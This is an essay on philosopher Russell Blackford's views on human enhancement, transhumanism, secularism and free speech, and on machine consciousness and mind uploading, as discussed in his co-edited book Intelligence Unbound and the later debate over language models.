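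He concedes that radical enhancement is different in that nobody has yet been through it, whereas a medical student can watch doctors at work. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiring to a known role and setting out on an adventure, and says that radical enhancement would be a high-risk adventure. A whole society that tried it would face even greater uncertainty. He concludes in both works that the path to radical enhancement must go through moderate enhancement, with pauses to take stock and decide whether to continue.

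This is sensible, but it only partly answers Agar. After each step, people will judge the results by values that the step itself helped to form, and a series of small changes could lead somewhere nobody at the start would have accepted. Still, gradual change would let cautious people learn from those who went first.

In the essay, Blackford also partly answers the complaint about relationships. He warns that if humans and their enhanced descendants stopped feeling spontaneous empathy for each other, cooperation could break down and civil strife might follow. He says enhancement should not undermine the social bonds that empathy supports.

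### How far he is a transhumanist

In *On the baggage of transhumanism* (2009), a guest post on another writer's blog, Blackford reduced transhumanism to a simple core. Within limits, it is desirable to use technology to enhance human capacities, and this will eventually produce people so altered that it makes sense to call them posthuman. He found this defensible, which arguably made him a transhumanist, but "a very conservative one as transhumanists go". He doubted that evolution has an inevitable direction and opposed "uplifting" animals to higher intelligence. (His doubts about superintelligence and uploading belong with his work on machine minds.)

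He was also wary of the label "transhumanist". When he discussed it on his blog in 2008, the novelist Greg Egan replied that calling oneself a transhumanist was "a useful filter to identify crackpots". Blackford supported the World Transhumanist Association's decision to trade as Humanity+. He said he would rather work with the bioethicist John Harris on immediate issues such as therapeutic cloning than with someone who hoped to become a brain the size of Jupiter.

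That month a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers issued a manifesto for undiluted transhumanism. In *On the Yes! statement by the Order of Cosmic Engineers*, Blackford agreed that transhumanists need not be bland or politically correct, but he wanted a broad movement with no required doctrine. He put the concern more strongly a few years later in *A Transhuman Future*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine. He still found the general thesis plausible, "even attractive", but feared that one vision of the future could become an orthodoxy and make the movement dogmatic and illiberal.

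Blackford resists the sort of vision Ted Chu presents in *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014). Chu holds that humanity's purpose is to create new cosmic beings, and that human happiness matters only as a means to such an end. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford asks where an obligation to create such beings could come from. He argues that it isn't in human laws or moral systems, and that few people desire a future they could neither share nor understand. He allows that Chu's goals may inspire some readers, but sees no reason anyone else must adopt them.

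### Religion, morality and free speech

Blackford told readers of The Conversation that his work often involves "sceptical scrutiny" of institutions that claim authority over how we live. He named religion, political ideology, morality and the law. His main books mostly fit this description.

*Freedom of Religion and the Secular State* (2012) updates the Enlightenment case for separating government from religion and applies it to disputes over the burqa and the teaching of evolution. Blackford recommends it as a companion to *Humanity Enhanced*, which makes a similar case against enforcing a moral code on parents. Blackford and the philosopher Udo Schüklenk edited *50 Voices of Disbelief* (2009), a collection of essays by atheists, and wrote *50 Great Myths About Atheism* (2013).

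*The Mystery of Moral Authority* (2016) applies the same scepticism to morality. Blackford argues that moral rules seem to bind us regardless of what we want or value, but that nothing gives them this objective authority. He regards morality as a social technology that is useful because it helps people live together, and that people can redesign when circumstances change. He bases his answer to Chu on this view.

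*The Tyranny of Opinion* (2019) fits less neatly because it is about the pressure to conform, which now comes from many sides and often through social media. An online crowd is hardly an institution and may claim no formal authority, but Mill had already warned that public opinion could control people as the law does. Blackford thinks liberals are often more afraid of each other than of conservatives, and he calls for a return to free inquiry and honest debate. *How We Became Post-Liberal* (2024, though some records say 2023) traces the rise of toleration and its recent decline. *At the Dawn of a Great Transition* is the partial exception, because people would have to decide what to do about radical enhancement even if nobody claimed the authority to tell them.

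Blackford's scepticism also creates a difficulty for his liberalism. If no moral rule has objective authority, neither does the rule that the state should leave people alone unless they harm others. He accepts that moral and political argument can often only appeal to values we hope others share, and that some conflicts of values in modern societies are probably permanent. Toleration is useful in those conditions, especially to anyone who might end up in the minority, but it is less useful to a majority that expects to stay in power.

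## Machine minds and uploading

In 2006, years before he co-edited a book on conscious machines and uploading, Blackford said he had "substantial reservations" about both. He was helping to maintain Wikipedia's article on transhumanism, and he complained that it tied the movement to projects that only some transhumanists support, such as building a fully conscious artificial intelligence (AI) and uploading people's personalities to computers. He did not explain his reservations there, but he argued that people can want longer lives and greater mental powers without supporting such projects.

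### Superintelligence, simulation and death

He had nevertheless been writing on related subjects for some time. *Dr. Russell Blackford*, an undated biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, lists an essay called "Singularity Shadow" among his articles for the conservative Australian magazine *Quadrant*. His subjects there included computer superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond any human's.

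The basic argument for expecting superintelligence goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, and so on until machines were far more intelligent than humans. In September 2006 Blackford spoke at RMIT University in Melbourne about the technological singularity as the American inventor Ray Kurzweil describes it. He reported afterwards that the discussion covered utilitarianism, the philosophy of mind and personal identity.

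"Try the Blue Pill: What's Wrong with Life in a Simulation?" (2004) was Blackford's contribution to a collection on *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in pods and feed their brains a simulated world. The hero can take a red pill and wake up, or a blue one and go back to believing that the simulation is real. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick had argued against choosing a simulated life, using an imaginary "experience machine" that gives its users any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things, not just experience doing them. In his title, Blackford instead recommends the blue pill and asks what is wrong with living in a simulation.

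The question bears on uploading, because an upload would probably spend much of its time in virtual reality. But the people in *The Matrix* have ordinary brains and are mistaken about where they are, whereas an upload might know where it was but not experience anything at all. Someone could therefore see nothing wrong with a simulated world and still refuse to upload.

"Should We Fear Death? Epicurean and Modern Arguments" appeared the same year in *The Scientific Conquest of Death*, a collection on life extension. Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because while we exist we are not dead, and afterwards there is nobody left to suffer. The usual modern reply is that death harms people by depriving them of good years. On the Epicurean view, someone who uploaded and left behind only a mindless replica would have lost nothing.

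By 2006, Blackford had made clear that he cared most about keeping and using our capacities for as long as possible, and he was baffled that anyone would argue for welcoming old age. But he doubted that curing ageing was a moral duty in any simple sense, since nobody could predict what would happen to a society whose members might live forever.

### The making of *Intelligence Unbound*

*Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014) contains 21 chapters, along with an introduction by each editor and an afterword by the bioethicist and lawyer Linda MacDonald Glenn. Many of the contributors came from circles Blackford already knew. Robin Hanson, Mark Walker and James Hughes had edited JET before him, and JET published papers on uploading by Walker and Nicholas Agar in 2011, while Blackford was its editor.

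In the book, Stuart Armstrong and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examine how well people have predicted progress in AI. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt offer nine ways to make an open-source AI more likely to be friendly to humans, and think governments are unlikely to control such research. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg asks how researchers should treat software copies of animals, which they would probably make before trying to copy a person. Hanson, an economist, describes a future society of emulated people, including its inequality, wars and clans.

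Several contributors oppose uploading or the hopes behind it. Agar calls uploading irrational, and the philosophers Iain Thomson and James Bodington argue that death is better than immortality. Max More, a founder of transhumanist philosophy who intends to upload himself, responds to the charge that uploaders hate the body.

The editors' dedications suggest how differently they came to the subject. Blackford thanked Aubrey Townsend, a Monash philosopher, "who handed me the tools". Broderick dedicated his to four fictional minds, including Isaac Asimov's robot R. Daneel Olivaw, in the hope that things would go better next time.

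Broderick is by far the more confident of the two. In his introduction, "Machines of Loving Grace (Let's Hope)", he expects genuinely intelligent machines within 25 to 100 years. He also thinks that if the mind is only the working of the brain and body, nothing prevents us from copying it. The method would be whole brain emulation, which means mapping a brain in enough detail to reproduce its functioning on a computer.

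Broderick estimates when computers will be able to simulate an entire human brain at its natural speed. Scientists using Japan's K supercomputer took 40 minutes, or 2,400 seconds, to simulate one second of activity in one per cent of a human brain. Simulating the entire brain in real time would therefore take 2,400 × 100, or about a quarter of a million, times the computing power. If power doubles every 18 months, that would take 18 doublings, or 27 years, and Broderick allows 30.

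A few pages later he estimates that the brain performs perhaps a hundred thousand trillion calculations a second. That is about 1/24,000 of the figure his first calculation implies, and the largest supercomputers passed it some years ago without anyone emulating a human brain. The date therefore depends heavily on which figure one uses, and even a fast computer can't emulate a brain without a sufficiently detailed map of one.

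### "Bring on the Machines"

Blackford's introduction is more cautious than its title. He begins with the digital devices people already carry and Hughes's proposal that phone apps could act as external consciences. He doubts that apps can answer the deepest moral questions, but thinks they can remind people of their goals and motivate them.

He then turns to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would soon take over culture from flesh-and-blood humans. The machines would either replace us or be us in a greatly transformed form. Blackford asks whether anything like this is plausible. He first warns about forecasts, citing Armstrong and ÓhÉigeartaigh's finding that predictions about AI have a poor record and that experts have done hardly better than anyone else. They recommend clearer models, more testable predictions and less confidence.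 Blackford himself had just quoted a prediction of 50 billion connected machines by 2020, but the actual number fell well short.

Although past forecasts have a poor record, Blackford does not dismiss the subject. He writes that change can creep up on people before they see what it means. He reports Michael Anissimov's view that AI will improve suddenly and fast, especially once AI systems take part in AI research. He also reports that the neuroscientist Randal Koene expects uploading to become a reality within a few decades. Blackford gives no date of his own.

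Blackford next asks whether a computer could be conscious or be a self. He accepts that machines without any inner life might be very useful and solve problems that have defeated us. But if they "think" only as computers did in 2014, "much of the charm is lost". As a philosopher, he is interested in a machine with sensations, emotions and desires comparable to ours.

This is a judgement about what is interesting rather than what is important. Broderick points out that submarines dive deeper than whales without being much like them, and that chess programs beat grandmasters without being self-aware. A superintelligent machine with no experiences could still transform the world or do terrible damage. Consciousness matters most for what we would owe the machine. By Blackford's reasoning about cloning, a machine that could suffer and reason would seem to deserve concern whatever its origin.

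Blackford says that most philosophers of mind believe thought and sensation depend causally on the brain, but how they do so remains a mystery. He gives the example of the belief that lions are carnivores. Something about the organisation of a person's brain makes it true that the person believes this, but nobody can say exactly what.

If mental states depend only on the computation the brain performs, then any physical system that performed the same computation would have the same mental states, whatever it was made of. Philosophers call such a system a functional isomorph, because its parts play the same roles and interact in the same pattern as the brain's. A computer that copied a brain in this way would then have that brain's beliefs and sensations, not merely imitate them.

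Blackford contrasts this with a computer model of a tornado. However detailed the model is, it will never damage a house, because a tornado does its damage through fast-moving air, and the model contains none. If consciousness similarly depends on the brain's physical make-up or on something the brain physically produces, simulating a brain will not produce a mind.

Simulating a process sometimes reproduces it. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add numbers, because adding is a kind of computation. The two sides disagree about whether feeling pain is more like adding numbers or more like blowing down a tree, which a simulated storm cannot do.

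John Searle, an American philosopher, argued for decades that computation alone could not produce a mind. He said a computer's output has no meaning until somebody with a mind interprets it. His best-known illustration is a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that mental states are biological phenomena, like growth and digestion.

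In the book, David Chalmers defends the view that a functional copy of a brain would be conscious, and Massimo Pigliucci replies to him. Chalmers says his opponents hold that no non-biological system can be conscious. Pigliucci rejects this description, and Blackford explains why. Theorists like Searle and Pigliucci accept that some unknown physical system might have the same causal powers as a brain. They deny only that a machine can think or feel merely by processing information as a digital computer does.

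Blackford observes that this does not explain what is crucial about the brain. He adds that it is not clear why thought or sensation should need a particular material. Moving air matters in a tornado because it hits things, but biological theorists have no comparable account of what neurons contribute that silicon cannot.

This is a fair challenge to Pigliucci's side, but not a refutation. Digestion needed particular chemicals even when nobody understood enzymes well enough to say why. Functionalists, who hold that a system's organisation makes it conscious, also have to explain why running the right computation should feel like anything.

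Chalmers has an argument meant to avoid that difficulty. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and the person goes on talking and acting exactly as before. If consciousness disappears along the way, either it vanishes at a single chip or it fades while the person sincerely insists that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both implausible, so he concludes that consciousness remains. A biological theorist can answer that the chips would produce the same words whether or not anyone was still conscious, so we should expect to miss the fading.

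The remaining sections of Blackford's introduction are "Into the machine…?", "Personal identity and survival", "Contemplating the unimaginable" and "The future is coming".

### Would the upload be the same person?

Even if an upload were conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. In *Mind Uploading*, a chapter taken from his longer 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers (2014) distinguishes replacing the brain bit by bit from scanning it and loading the result into a computer. He thinks people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of machines, so he considers the choice of method a serious practical question.

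Chalmers's two main arguments support opposite conclusions. In the first, a scanner copies someone's brain without harming it. The original person still exists, so the copy must be a different person. Destroying the original afterwards would not seem to change who the copy is, which suggests that destructive uploading is death followed by replacement. In the second, doctors replace one per cent of the brain each month. The patient surely survives the first month, and no later month looks any different, so the patient seems to survive the whole process. Chalmers regards gradual uploading as the safest kind.

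Other contributors disagree about whether a person would survive uploading. Pigliucci compares uploading to the transporter in *Star Trek*, which in his view kills Captain Kirk each time he uses it. Walker thinks a person is more like a novel than one printed copy of it, so you survive as long as some copy does. This makes uploading safe, but it oddly implies that two copies of you living separate lives in separate cities would both be you.

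Agar asks whether uploading would be a sensible gamble, given that philosophers may never settle the matter. He calls his argument "Searle's Wager", after Pascal's case for betting on God. If Searle is right about computers, uploaders die and leave a mindless machine behind. Let *p* be the chance that uploading preserves you, *G* what you would gain over staying biological, and *L* what you would lose by dying. Uploading is worth it only if

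*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

With a 90% chance of survival, the gain has to be more than a ninth of the loss. A small risk of death is therefore not enough to make Agar's case, and he also argues that the loss would be very large and the gain small or even negative. Both claims rest on his expectation that medicine will also offer biological people much longer lives by the time anyone can upload. A forum summary, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, calls this assumption "curiously techno-optimistic".

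The wager is much weaker for the dying, who have little to lose. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* describes a patient with an untreatable illness who uploads before his body is buried, and asks whether he has survived. Broderick raises the same case in his introduction and adds that waiting is risky too, because disease may destroy too much of the brain for a scan to recover.

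Broderick considers the question of identity unsettled but "in a sense" moot, because people who believe they will survive will buy the service anyway. He expects the uploads to have few regrets, since they will share their predecessors' memories and dispositions. He may be right about the market, but the uploads' satisfaction would not be evidence that the customers had survived, because a copy that remembers choosing to upload would be satisfied even if the customer had died.

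### Since the book

Blackford has made no known public statement on the AI systems that have appeared since 2023, though he may have commented somewhere less prominent. He doesn't discuss them in his 2024 blog posts. He came nearest in his submission on the misinformation bill, where he compared the effect of digital platforms on public discussion with that of the printing press and warned that heavy regulation would discourage innovation.

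Brain emulation has moved more slowly than Broderick hoped. He had pointed to the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme with a planned budget of €1.3 billion. It cost about €600 million and finished in 2023 without producing a virtual human brain. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring map alone does not show how each neuron behaves.

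The argument about consciousness has shifted to language models, which were not built by copying brains. Thiago França asked whether they could be conscious in a December 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. The biologist Richard Dawkins published an essay about Anthropic's model, subtitled "Claude appears to be conscious", and the hosts of the Conspicuous Cognition Podcast used it to start a discussion of behaviour as evidence of consciousness. The argument from functional copies gives such claims little support. Someone can agree with Chalmers that a perfect working copy of a brain would be conscious and still doubt that a chatbot is, because its organisation is so different from a brain's.

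In *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2025), Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru address a question close to Blackford's about materials. They accept that the brain computes, but argue that its computation is "scale-integrated and substrate-dependent". Engineers can separate a digital computer's program from the hardware that runs it, but Milinkovic and Aru say that continuous physical processes at several scales in the brain shape one another, so the material is part of the computation. If they are right, running a brain's wiring diagram on an ordinary computer would leave out some of what the brain does, so the result would not be a functional copy.
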